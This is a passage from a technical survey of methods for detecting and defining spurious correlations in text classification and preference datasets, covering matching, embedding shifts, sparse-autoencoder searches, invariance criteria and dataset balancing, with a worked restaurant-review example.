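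Both methods depend on accurate labels for the other concept. If the table's labels for an earlier visit were only 90% accurate, with random errors, stratifying by them would give odds ratios for food of about 4.3 among reviews labelled as mentioning an earlier visit and 2.1 among the rest, although the true value is 1 in both groups. A researcher who adjusts for a badly labelled concept can therefore wrongly conclude that food has its own association with the task label.

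Neither method can separate concepts that always occur together. If every food review mentioned an earlier visit and no other review did, the counts would be the same whether the label was related to food or to earlier visits. The developer would have to collect or write reviews that contain one concept without the other.

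## Searching a dataset for concepts nobody has listed

Every measure in the previous section requires a concept label, so it can flag only concepts that someone thought to label. An auditor of the 1,000 restaurant reviews might test food, birthdays and earlier visits but never consider reviews that open with a rhetorical question. Reading the texts helps when there are few of them, but a reader can easily miss a rare pattern in a million texts. Several methods therefore search the data for candidate concepts. Early methods return single words, while recent ones return concepts that can cover many words.

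### Sorting suspicious words

Wang and Culotta start with the words that a simple classifier weights most heavily, between 270 and 366 in each of four datasets of short texts. Some of these words are genuine signs of the label, like "enjoyable", and others are spurious, like "Spielberg". To separate them, Wang and Culotta use matching, a technique from research on treatment effects. It compares cases that are alike except for the treatment, which here is the presence of a word.

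For each sentence that contains the word, they take up to five words on either side and look for the most similar context elsewhere in the data. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of Kevin", and both of those are positive. The word's estimated effect is the average difference in label,

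τ = (1/N) × Σ (y − y*),

where N is the number of sentences with the word, y is the label of each sentence and y* is the label of its closest match. With positive coded as 1 and negative as −1, the "refreshing" pair contributes 2 and the "Spielberg" pair contributes 0.

A small dataset often contains no close match, which makes the average effect unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore train a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, using the average effect, several measures of how close the matches were, and the word's weight in the first classifier. With 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, it reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. AUC here is the probability that the classifier ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one, so guessing gives 0.5. A word classifier trained on one dataset also worked on another without much loss, which saves labelling new words each time.

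This method is useful for sorting a list, but it cannot find a problem that isn't on the list. It also cannot group words into a concept like food, so it misses a correlation spread thinly over many related words.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) look instead at how training changes a word's embedding. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative and every review containing "book" was positive, and trained RoBERTa on the result. Before this training, the words with embeddings closest to that of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted".

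To score this shift, Chew and colleagues take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training, feed them to a reference model trained on unfiltered data, and average the change in the predicted probability of one label. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases. The association did not noticeably spread to this near-synonym, perhaps because the reviews that said "film" but not "movie" still included examples of both labels.

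The score depends on a reference model that has not learned the bias. Chew and colleagues had one because they planted the bias themselves, but an auditor with a new dataset usually will not have one. A high score also shows only that training has linked the word to a label, so a word that is a legitimate sign of the label in one field, such as "undercooked" in restaurant reviews, might also get a high score.

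### Reading a dataset with a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to turn the embedding of each token (a word or part of a word) into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the embedding from that list. The numbers in the list are called features. Because only a few features can be nonzero for any token, each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as dogs or sarcasm, which nobody has to name beforehand.

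In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such features as concept labels for whole datasets. They pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features. For each feature, they take its highest value on any token in the text and convert it to present or absent. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the texts or the one that will be trained on them. Another language model described 61,521 of the features by comparing phrases that activate each feature with phrases that do not.

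The search then looks for pairs of features that occur in the same texts more often than chance would produce. With 61,521 features there are about 1.9 billion pairs, and most of the strong ones are trivial, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues keep pairs that have a high normalised PMI (for example, above 0.6) and descriptions that differ in meaning (embedding similarity below 0.2). They also discard features that respond to syntax, and pairs whose features mostly respond to the same or neighbouring tokens, since such pairs are often one concept described in two ways.

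They tested the search by planting correlations in 10 texts written by a language model and adding these to 990 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of training text. The planted combinations were Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE search recovered them. For comparison, they gave the same texts to a language model and asked for up to 10 correlations between meaningfully different features, "even if small". Its answers depended on the order of the texts. It found the planted correlations in only some of 10 reshufflings, even with its output randomness set to zero.

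A larger test used 10,000 texts, which the language model read in 10 batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each correlation, by the share of texts that were planted.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
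| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE. At 0.2%, a batch contains only about two planted texts, and the language model was limited to 10 correlations per batch, while the SAE search returns every pair above its thresholds. Jiang and colleagues also counted a pair as relevant if its descriptions contained certain keywords, so a feature for Russian text could count towards the Croatian correlation. They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, so a current model may do better. But the language model's sensitivity to order is a drawback in an audit, because a second run on the same data can give a different answer.

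The SAE search found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion in 5,000 comments from CivilComments. Borkan and colleagues were worried about this pattern when they released the dataset, and the search found it without using their identity labels. Jiang and colleagues then used a language model to relabel a subset of the comments for each concept, and most of the correlations remained. Pairs that a language model proposed directly generally had weaker correlations on this check. For instance, one proposed pair was criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the two never occurred together in the sample of 1,000 comments.

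Some correlations reflect where the texts came from. In the Pile, question-and-answer features correlated with software features because many of the texts are from the programming forum StackExchange, and biographical features correlated with features for category lists because other texts are from Wikipedia.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues' most complete example concerns the training data of Tulu-3, an openly published chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The data consist of prompts and model answers, so an unwanted correlation can link a property of the prompt to a property of the answer. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and answers, features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the answer. An auditor would be unlikely to list that pair in advance, and the language-model baseline did not find it.

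The pair came from mathematics problems whose answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3's developers had told the model that generated these answers to include the sentence as part of its formatting instructions. Jiang and colleagues compared parts of the dataset and identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the sentence, including having several parts and involving a character. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and collected Tulu-3's answers.

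Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never used it. Some coding problems with several parts and a character also triggered the phrase, even though it doesn't belong there. Problems with a single part and no character triggered it less. So the model had learned to associate the phrase with some accidental properties of the mathematics prompts as well as with their subject.

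### When one half of the pair is a task label

In an ordinary classification dataset, one member of each pair is the task label, which is already known, so the search only has to cover the features. This reduces the number of pairs from 1.9 billion to about 61,500 for each label.

However, this search cannot use a threshold on normalised PMI. In the 1,000 reviews, food and praise have a normalised PMI of only 0.31, so a cutoff of 0.6 would discard them. A common label limits how high the score can go, however reliable the concept is, and the problem is worse for rare concepts. If a concept occurred in 1% of the reviews and all of those reviews were positive, its PMI would be log₂(1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.74 bits, where 0.6 is the share of all reviews that are positive. Dividing by −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 gives a normalised PMI of 0.11.

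An odds ratio with a corrected significance test avoids this problem, but the correction is severe with so many features. With 61,521 tests and an overall level of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is a p-value of about one in 1.2 million. The food concept passes easily, but a rare concept in a dataset of this size would need nearly 30 mentions, all in positive reviews, to pass.

Jiang and colleagues have a simpler procedure for comparing two datasets, which would also work on the positive and negative halves of a single dataset. They calculate the share of texts in each dataset that contain a feature, then rank features by the difference. They tested this on film descriptions from different genres and on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones, and had GPT-5 rate how well the top five features matched the known difference. On a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related, the averages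 were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some matches were indirect. For answers rewritten in an "organized" tone, one leading feature was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content".

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that trains an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selects the features that best predict a target variable, and has a language model describe each one. The target can be a task label or the number of clicks on a headline. On synthetic data with known answers, the paper reports an advantage of at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the right answers a method finds with the share of its answers that are right.

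*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that, unlike the previous two methods, looks inside the classifier. It uses an SAE trained on the classifier's internal activity, for example that of a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. For each feature, the tool counts the articles that activate it by true and predicted topic. A user can then rank features by the share of those articles that are about business, or by the share that the classifier misclassifies as business. The second ranking is closer to a search for shortcuts, because a feature associated with one particular error may be misleading the classifier. The feature could also mark articles that are hard to classify or wrongly labelled. The five doctoral students who tried the tool could not always tell these cases apart, because it showed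 them only short excerpts.

### Chosen and rejected responses

Much recent work of this kind concerns preference data, from which chat models learn what people like. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and the task label is the annotator's choice between them. Here a shortcut is any property of responses that a model learns to favour even though nobody meant to reward it.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search seven such datasets. They subtract the embedding of one response from that of the other and train an SAE on the differences, so each feature represents a way two responses can differ. The SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs where it is strongly active. A second language model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep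 the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values. They then use a logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to the annotator's choice among pairs with the same difference in length. They control for length because annotators often prefer longer responses, and many other properties correlate with length.

Using only the 32 features to predict which response annotators chose gave an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained on the full text of the responses. The features therefore capture about two thirds of that model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could include shortcuts that the features miss.

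In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbot answers, responses that refused the request had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower, the largest effect in that dataset. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and the winning response complied. In another dataset, Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability appeared to be irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. A model trained on these preferences could nevertheless learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

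Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal pattern affects a trained model. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the pattern was strongest, then trained a preference model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench2, a benchmark for such models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other questions did not change significantly. A model that scores far below chance has learned to prefer unsafe answers, and swapping these labels largely removed that preference.

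The main alternative is again to ask a language model to find the patterns directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses prompts to extract written principles that explain a set of preferences. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the prompting method, which missed the unsafe ones in LMArena. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose rules as code, and mostly found length and formatting patterns in RewardBench2.

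In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted how training would change a model. They used Dolci, an open preference dataset, and an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs often split one behaviour into many narrow features, so the team first grouped features that tend to occur together. They then grouped the items by the concepts present in either response, regardless of which one the annotator chose. Within each group, they measured whether a concept was more common in the chosen or the rejected response, and compared the result with the rest of the dataset. This comparison allows for chosen responses that may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. They kept only patterns that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

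Bhalla and colleagues compared how often each group of features appeared in the model's answers before and after training it on Dolci. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions from a second version of the search, which looked for preferences specific to certain kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

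The 90% is high, but it partly reflects the design. The same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements, on prompts from the same dataset, so a badly described feature could still predict itself well. Separate safety tests provide firmer evidence. The search had found that some Dolci items reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after training, the model did worse on standard tests of whether it resists such requests.

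### Checking the candidates

A search like this produces a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Each of Movva and colleagues' SAEs had 32 features, and an average of only 19.6 had a description that passed the significance test. Across all 32, the correlation between the description's labels and the feature's values averaged 0.33, so passing the test does not make a description accurate. One student who tried SAEfarer thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

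The choice of SAE also determines what a search can find. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that learned its features from chatbot conversations, and it retrieved chatbot answers better than some other kinds of text. They suspect that some features lack descriptions because Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, removed many harmful ones. That is a serious gap for anyone auditing toxic comments. A larger SAE can also find more distinct features, though with more repetition. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues got 24 distinct features from an SAE with 32 features and 72 from one with 128.

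Even a suitable SAE can split a concept such as food into separate features for steak, burgers and desserts, each too weakly associated with praise to pass a strict test. A general food feature may also stay inactive in texts where a narrower one activates instead, a problem known as feature absorption. The filter for dissimilar descriptions can remove real findings too. It might discard a link between "insults" and "hostile remarks about religion" as obvious, although a developer of a toxicity classifier would want to know about it. Finding no correlations is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

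Once a search has suggested a concept, there is little reason to keep using the SAE to measure it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts but less good at detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built directly on the language model's internal activity. In another comparison, covering 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the SAE.

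It is better to write a definition of the concept and label a fresh sample of texts by hand or with a language model. Farahat's precautions apply here too, so the sample should include texts in which the feature was inactive, and the labellers should not see the task label. In the restaurant reviews, a feature described as "mentions food" might respond mainly to enthusiastic descriptions of food. It would then be strongly associated with positive reviews, but much of that association could disappear when someone labels every mention of food, including complaints such as the one about the overdressed Thai steak.

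## Which correlations count as spurious

Counts like those for the 1,000 restaurant reviews are not enough to decide whether a classifier may use a correlation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a third factor rather than from one variable causing the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers on the subject for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected to correlations because they fail on new data (44% of papers), are irrelevant to the task (36%), cause harm (28%) or play no part in how a person would do the task (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

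The reasons for calling a correlation spurious can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help predict the tides. They also point out that researchers who want correlations to "generalise" seldom say to which data. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so every correlation would fail this requirement unless the researchers specified the data.

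### The case against "amazing"

Gardner and colleagues avoid such judgements by counting every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious. They call a task a competency problem if each label is equally likely whichever feature a text contains, so that no single feature gives any information about the label. They argue that language understanding tasks should meet this condition.

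Gardner and colleagues count the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label as spurious, although they accept that a film review containing the word is more likely to be positive. They attribute the correlation to how often reviewers use certain phrases, not to how words combine to produce a meaning. A competent speaker of English recognises "It is amazing that anyone paid to see this" as a complaint. If "amazing" alone predicts the answers in a test, the test cannot distinguish that speaker from a program that looks for the word.

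The argument is therefore strongest for evaluation. Gardner and colleagues say that using the word helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but is a distraction if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their standard also counts correlations that few people would think to question as spurious, for example the one between "for" and the neutral label in SNLI.

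Gardner and colleagues offer some evidence that correlations between words and labels matter for training too. Another team had found that models trained on a selection of "ambiguous" SNLI examples generalised better than models trained on the full dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words correlated with a label in these examples than in a random sample of the same size. The selection probably changed other things as well, so the better generalisation may have a different cause.

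### Pizza, sushi and negation

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines the proposal using an artificial language simple enough that every probability can be calculated. Each sentence consists of a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi wasn't disappointing". The task label is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective.

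A grammar samples the dish and the sentiment of each sentence together. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4, where α sets the strength of the correlation. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
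| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

Of the 50 pizza sentences, 40 (80%) are positive, compared with 20% of the sushi sentences. The dish therefore predicts the label well, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. The correlation exists only because the grammar tends to pair pizza with praise, as reviewers who love pizza would.

A concept can also affect the label without being correlated with it, as negation can in sentiment classification. Suppose that half of the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" and "delicious" each appear in half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, so neither word alone gives any information about the label. But adding or removing the negation flips the sentiment of every sentence, so a classifier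 must use the negation to predict the sentiment reliably.

This perfect balance requires half of all sentences to contain a negation, which is unlikely in real text. Suppose 10% of positive sentences and 30% of negative ones contain one. Then 25% of sentences with a negation are positive (10 ÷ (10 + 30)), as are 75% of sentences with a positive adjective (90 ÷ (90 + 30)). The negation and the adjective are both spurious by the standard of Gardner and colleagues, although nothing is wrong with the data. Eisenstein notes that a larger grammar would need more of these balances, so hardly any natural dataset could meet the standard. This is a strong objection to the standard as a definition, but a weaker one to its use in tests, since a test designer can include as many negations as necessary.

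Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that are correlated with the label even though changing them would not change the label. "Pizza" fits this description, but "amazing" and the negation do not. Correlations like the one with "pizza" are also more likely to fail in other data, where reviewers could plausibly dislike pizza but are much less likely to use "amazing" as a negative word.

Someone who understands the task has to judge what would happen to the label if the feature changed. Eisenstein therefore concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. His own criterion treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, so it does not explain why many researchers would accept a link between "delicious" and praise more readily than one between "wasn't" and complaint.

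### Invariance and the direction of causation

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea of changing only the concept into a formal requirement. Let Z be the concept, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the concept had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

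f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A sentiment classifier that is invariant to the dish would give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this requirement directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out the pattern that an invariant classifier's predictions should show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label influenced the text or the text influenced the label.

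If a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, the label influences the text. Predictions should then be unrelated to the concept among texts with the same label. If readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text influences the label. In this case, if the concept and the label are correlated because of a hidden common cause, predictions should be unrelated to the concept across the whole dataset. For example, people who review books might be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews might vote more generously. Cheerful reviews would then get more votes even if cheerfulness had no effect on the voters.

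Choosing the wrong pattern can reduce accuracy. In the 1,000 restaurant reviews, a perfect classifier labels 400 of the 500 food reviews positive and 200 of the other 500. It passes the comparison within each label, because it gets every review right whether or not the review mentions food. But it fails the comparison across the whole dataset, because it labels more food reviews positive. A classifier that labelled the same number of reviews positive in both halves would make at least 200 mistakes, which limits its accuracy to 80%.

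Veitch and colleagues tested both patterns by penalising BERT models during training for departing from one or the other. In one experiment, the models predicted from an Amazon review whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". In this task, the tag influences the text. The researchers selected the reviews so that sentiment was correlated with the tag. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched this causal direction made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive.

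They also tried both penalties on MNLI, with negation as the concept. MNLI's crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label influenced the text. The matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The mismatched penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. The matching penalty does not force a model to ignore negation, since a perfect classifier that uses negation would still satisfy it.

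However, the direction of causation is often unclear. A customer's star rating comes before the review and an annotator's sentiment label comes after it, but the two may agree for every review. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) treat a diagnosis as a cause of the text in a medical record, and a content moderation label as an effect of the text.

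Even when the direction is clear, the pattern may not apply. In Eisenstein's grammar, the text determines the label. A perfect classifier gives the same answer when only the dish changes, so it is counterfactually invariant by definition. But it labels 80% of pizza sentences and only 20% of sushi sentences positive, so it fails the comparison across the whole dataset. Veitch and colleagues assume in their derivation that the parts of the text unaffected by the concept are also statistically independent of it. This assumption fails in the grammar because positive adjectives tend to occur with pizza. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

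Invariance is not always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness classifier invariant to enthusiasm could not use the extra detail, even though it is useful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether to call such a link spurious.

### Irrelevant and necessary features

A director's name and the word "not" can both mislead a classifier, but ignoring "not" would be a mistake. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates such cases using two probabilities from research on causation.

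The probability of necessity is the probability that a text with both the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. Both are averages over many texts.

For a director's name, both probabilities are close to zero. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name, and adding "Spielberg" to a negative review does not make it positive. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant.

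Negation has a high probability of necessity. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". A reader can't tell that these contradict each other without knowing that the hypothesis contains "not". But adding "not" to an arbitrary item often produces no contradiction, so the probability of sufficiency is low. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary, although this is true only on average. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction does not depend on "not".

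They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Applied strictly, this definition makes almost every feature of language at least slightly spurious, because some context can nearly always change its effect. They concede this and suggest treating features with a high probability of sufficiency as genuine. For example, the sentence "the movie is brilliant" would count as genuine because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive.

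The score can give strange results. In Eisenstein's grammar, adding a negation to "was delicious" always makes the sentence negative, so negation has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a spuriousness of zero. But adding a negation to "was disappointing" makes the sentence positive, and the calculation leaves this case out because the original sentence already has the negative label. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than the score because it indicates whether a model should ignore a feature or combine it with the rest of the text.

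Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on MNLI with one feature of each kind. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. They edited the hypotheses so that 25% of the examples had this ending and 90% of those were neutral. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. High overlap often goes with entailment, as when "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Changing a shared word, such as "actor" to "teacher", usually changes the label.

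To test balancing, they split examples by whether they contained "!!", gave each group equal numbers of every label, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar in both groups. When they split examples by overlap instead, a model trained on high overlap did poorly on low overlap, especially on entailment. The two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only need to know that "whole week" means "entire week", while with low overlap it may need to know that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. This is a severe test because the model trains on only one group, whereas a developer would normally balance the labels and train on both.

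They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation with INLP, which repeatedly removes the information a simple classifier uses to detect the feature. Removing "!!" had little effect on task accuracy. Removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap examples that were not entailments. The model appears to need information about overlap to get these examples right, even though it would get them wrong if it relied on overlap alone.

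After balancing, "!!" also became harder to detect in the representation. A score for how easily a simple classifier can extract a feature fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!" but hardly changed for overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. Two other debiasing methods reduced the score for "!!" much less or not at all, so the contrast between the two features is clearest for balancing. A feature that remains detectable after debiasing may be one the model needs.

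Necessary features, such as "not", are also harder to test. A researcher can check whether a model relies on a director's name by replacing the name and seeing whether the prediction changes. But replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so a change isn't evidence of a problem. The researcher instead needs texts that contain the feature but don't have the label it usually appears with, and these texts may be hard to classify for other reasons.

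Joshi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with word overlap. RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on high-overlap MNLI examples that were not entailments, but only 56.2% on such examples from HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw the authors. A model can fail on that sentence because it relies on overlap or because it has not learned how "probably" works. Using the HANS score alone therefore overestimates how much the model relies on overlap, while using the MNLI score may underestimate it if the MNLI examples contain other clues.

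### How much balancing is enough

If every single-word correlation is spurious, a natural remedy is to balance the dataset until no word predicts a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this would leave some spurious correlations in place, and that balancing further would remove useful information.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
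| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset is balanced for single words. A model can still label every text correctly by memorising the word pairs. It might then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have to guess the label of "good" alone.

Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be negative as often as positive, leaving nothing to learn from these texts. Likewise, in a dataset of longer texts, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough useful ones.

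Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried balancing real datasets by reweighting training examples so that thousands of words became less predictive of any label. In SNLI, this reduced the average deviation from equal label shares from 0.057 to 0.040 across 3,866 words. But for a random sample of two-word phrases, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122. The deviation for two-word phrases also rose in datasets about matching questions to answers and identifying duplicate questions.

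They then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word occurred with its usual label and examples where it did not. On SNLI and the duplicate questions, the model was still significantly more accurate when the word had its usual label, though the evidence was weaker than before. On the question-and-answer data, the difference was no longer significant.

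Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the data may not be enough to remove bias from models, but their results support a narrower conclusion because the weighting left much of the SNLI correlation in place. The examples that go against the correlation may also be harder. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what someone prefers, so hypotheses containing "favorite" are mostly neutral. They suggest that the exceptions may be of lower quality.

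Another objection from Schwartz and Stanovsky would apply even if balancing worked perfectly. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but a reader without it would understand less. A model should therefore learn such defaults and when the context overrides them. When the context is insufficient, they would often prefer the model to request more information or decline to answer. But a sentiment model they tried gave a positive label with 99.99% confidence to a sentence saying only that a film had differed from the writer's expectations, "to my great surprise".

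In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) propose a compromise for features that are useful but easy to overuse. Film reviewers often include a score such as "8/10". The score can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but it helps when the rest is ambiguous. They estimate how much adding the feature would change the correct label on average if the rest of the text stayed the same, then train the classifier to give the feature that much influence. On film reviews and toxic comments, this improved accuracy on minority groups and overall, compared with ordinary training.

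The estimate requires similar texts with and without the feature. If "9/10" appears only in reviews that are full of praise, the data contain almost no evidence about what the score adds. Bansal and Sharma also suggest setting the feature's influence to zero where fairness requires it.

### Deciding about food, negation and identity terms

An auditor can use these arguments to test whether a correlation is spurious. The auditor first writes down what the task label means and where the developer intends to use the classifier. The auditor then samples texts that contain the concept, changes only the concept, and asks people who know the task to label the new versions without seeing the original labels. If the labels rarely change, the classifier should normally ignore the concept. If they often change, the classifier needs to use the concept but should not predict the label from it alone.

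**Food in restaurant reviews.** The edit should replace the food with another subject and keep the opinion. For example, the sentence about the Thai steak could describe a cabaret act as "overdressed and underwhelming" instead, and it would still be negative. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the complaint along with the food. If the labels stay the same in all of 50 such edits, the auditor can be about 95% confident that replacing the food this way would change fewer than 6% of labels in reviews like these. The correlation between mentioning food and praise would then be spurious for this task. A reviewer's opinion of the food is a different concept, and changing "delicious" to "greasy" should often change the label.

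When a review mentions food but expresses no opinion, letting the classifier decline to answer avoids two problems with using the correlation to guess. "Positive" would probably be the better guess on this website, but it could fail on another, and a classifier that learns to guess this way may also do so for reviews with a clear opinion.

**Negation in natural language inference.** Removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a classifier has to use it. But the part of negation's correlation with the contradiction label that comes from crowd workers' writing habits is spurious. To test whether a classifier treats negation as sufficient evidence of contradiction, the auditor needs examples that contain negation and are not contradictions, such as "The shop is not open on Mondays", which follows from "The shop is closed on Mondays". Simple sentences like these are best,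 because a failure on an unusual construction may have nothing to do with negation.

**Identity terms in toxic comments.** Online abuse often targets minority groups, so comments that mention them are more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, and it may well hold wherever a developer uses a toxicity classifier. It is legitimate by the standard of generalisation. But a classifier that relies on it will flag harmless comments, including those in which people mention their own identity.

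Replacing one identity term with another usually leaves the correct label unchanged. However, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) notes that harmless comments about "black power" are more likely to become toxic if "white power" replaces the phrase. Annotators therefore need to relabel the edited comments, and the auditor should set aside phrases in which the term changes the meaning. For the remaining comments, the main reason to call the correlation spurious is that the resulting mistakes harm the people whom moderation should protect. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who generally want models to keep their default assumptions, make an exception for social biases.

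Treating the correlation between identity terms and toxicity as spurious means that the classifier should not wrongly flag harmless comments more often because they mention a group. It can still flag a larger share of comments about that group if more of them are toxic. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 comments mentioning a group are toxic, compared with 100 of 1,000 others. To flag the same share of both sets, the classifier would have to miss toxic comments or flag harmless ones at least 200 times. It is better to compare how often it flags harmless comments in each set, and then how often it flags toxic ones.

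## Training experiments that vary the correlation

Researchers can judge whether a correlation is spurious by reasoning about the task, but finding out whether a model learns it requires an experiment. They usually train the same model separately on several versions of a dataset, varying how strongly the concept correlates with the label, and compare the errors on the same test texts. One could make three such versions from the 1,000 restaurant reviews.

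| Version | Food, positive | Food, negative | No food, positive | No food, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Strengthened | 400 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

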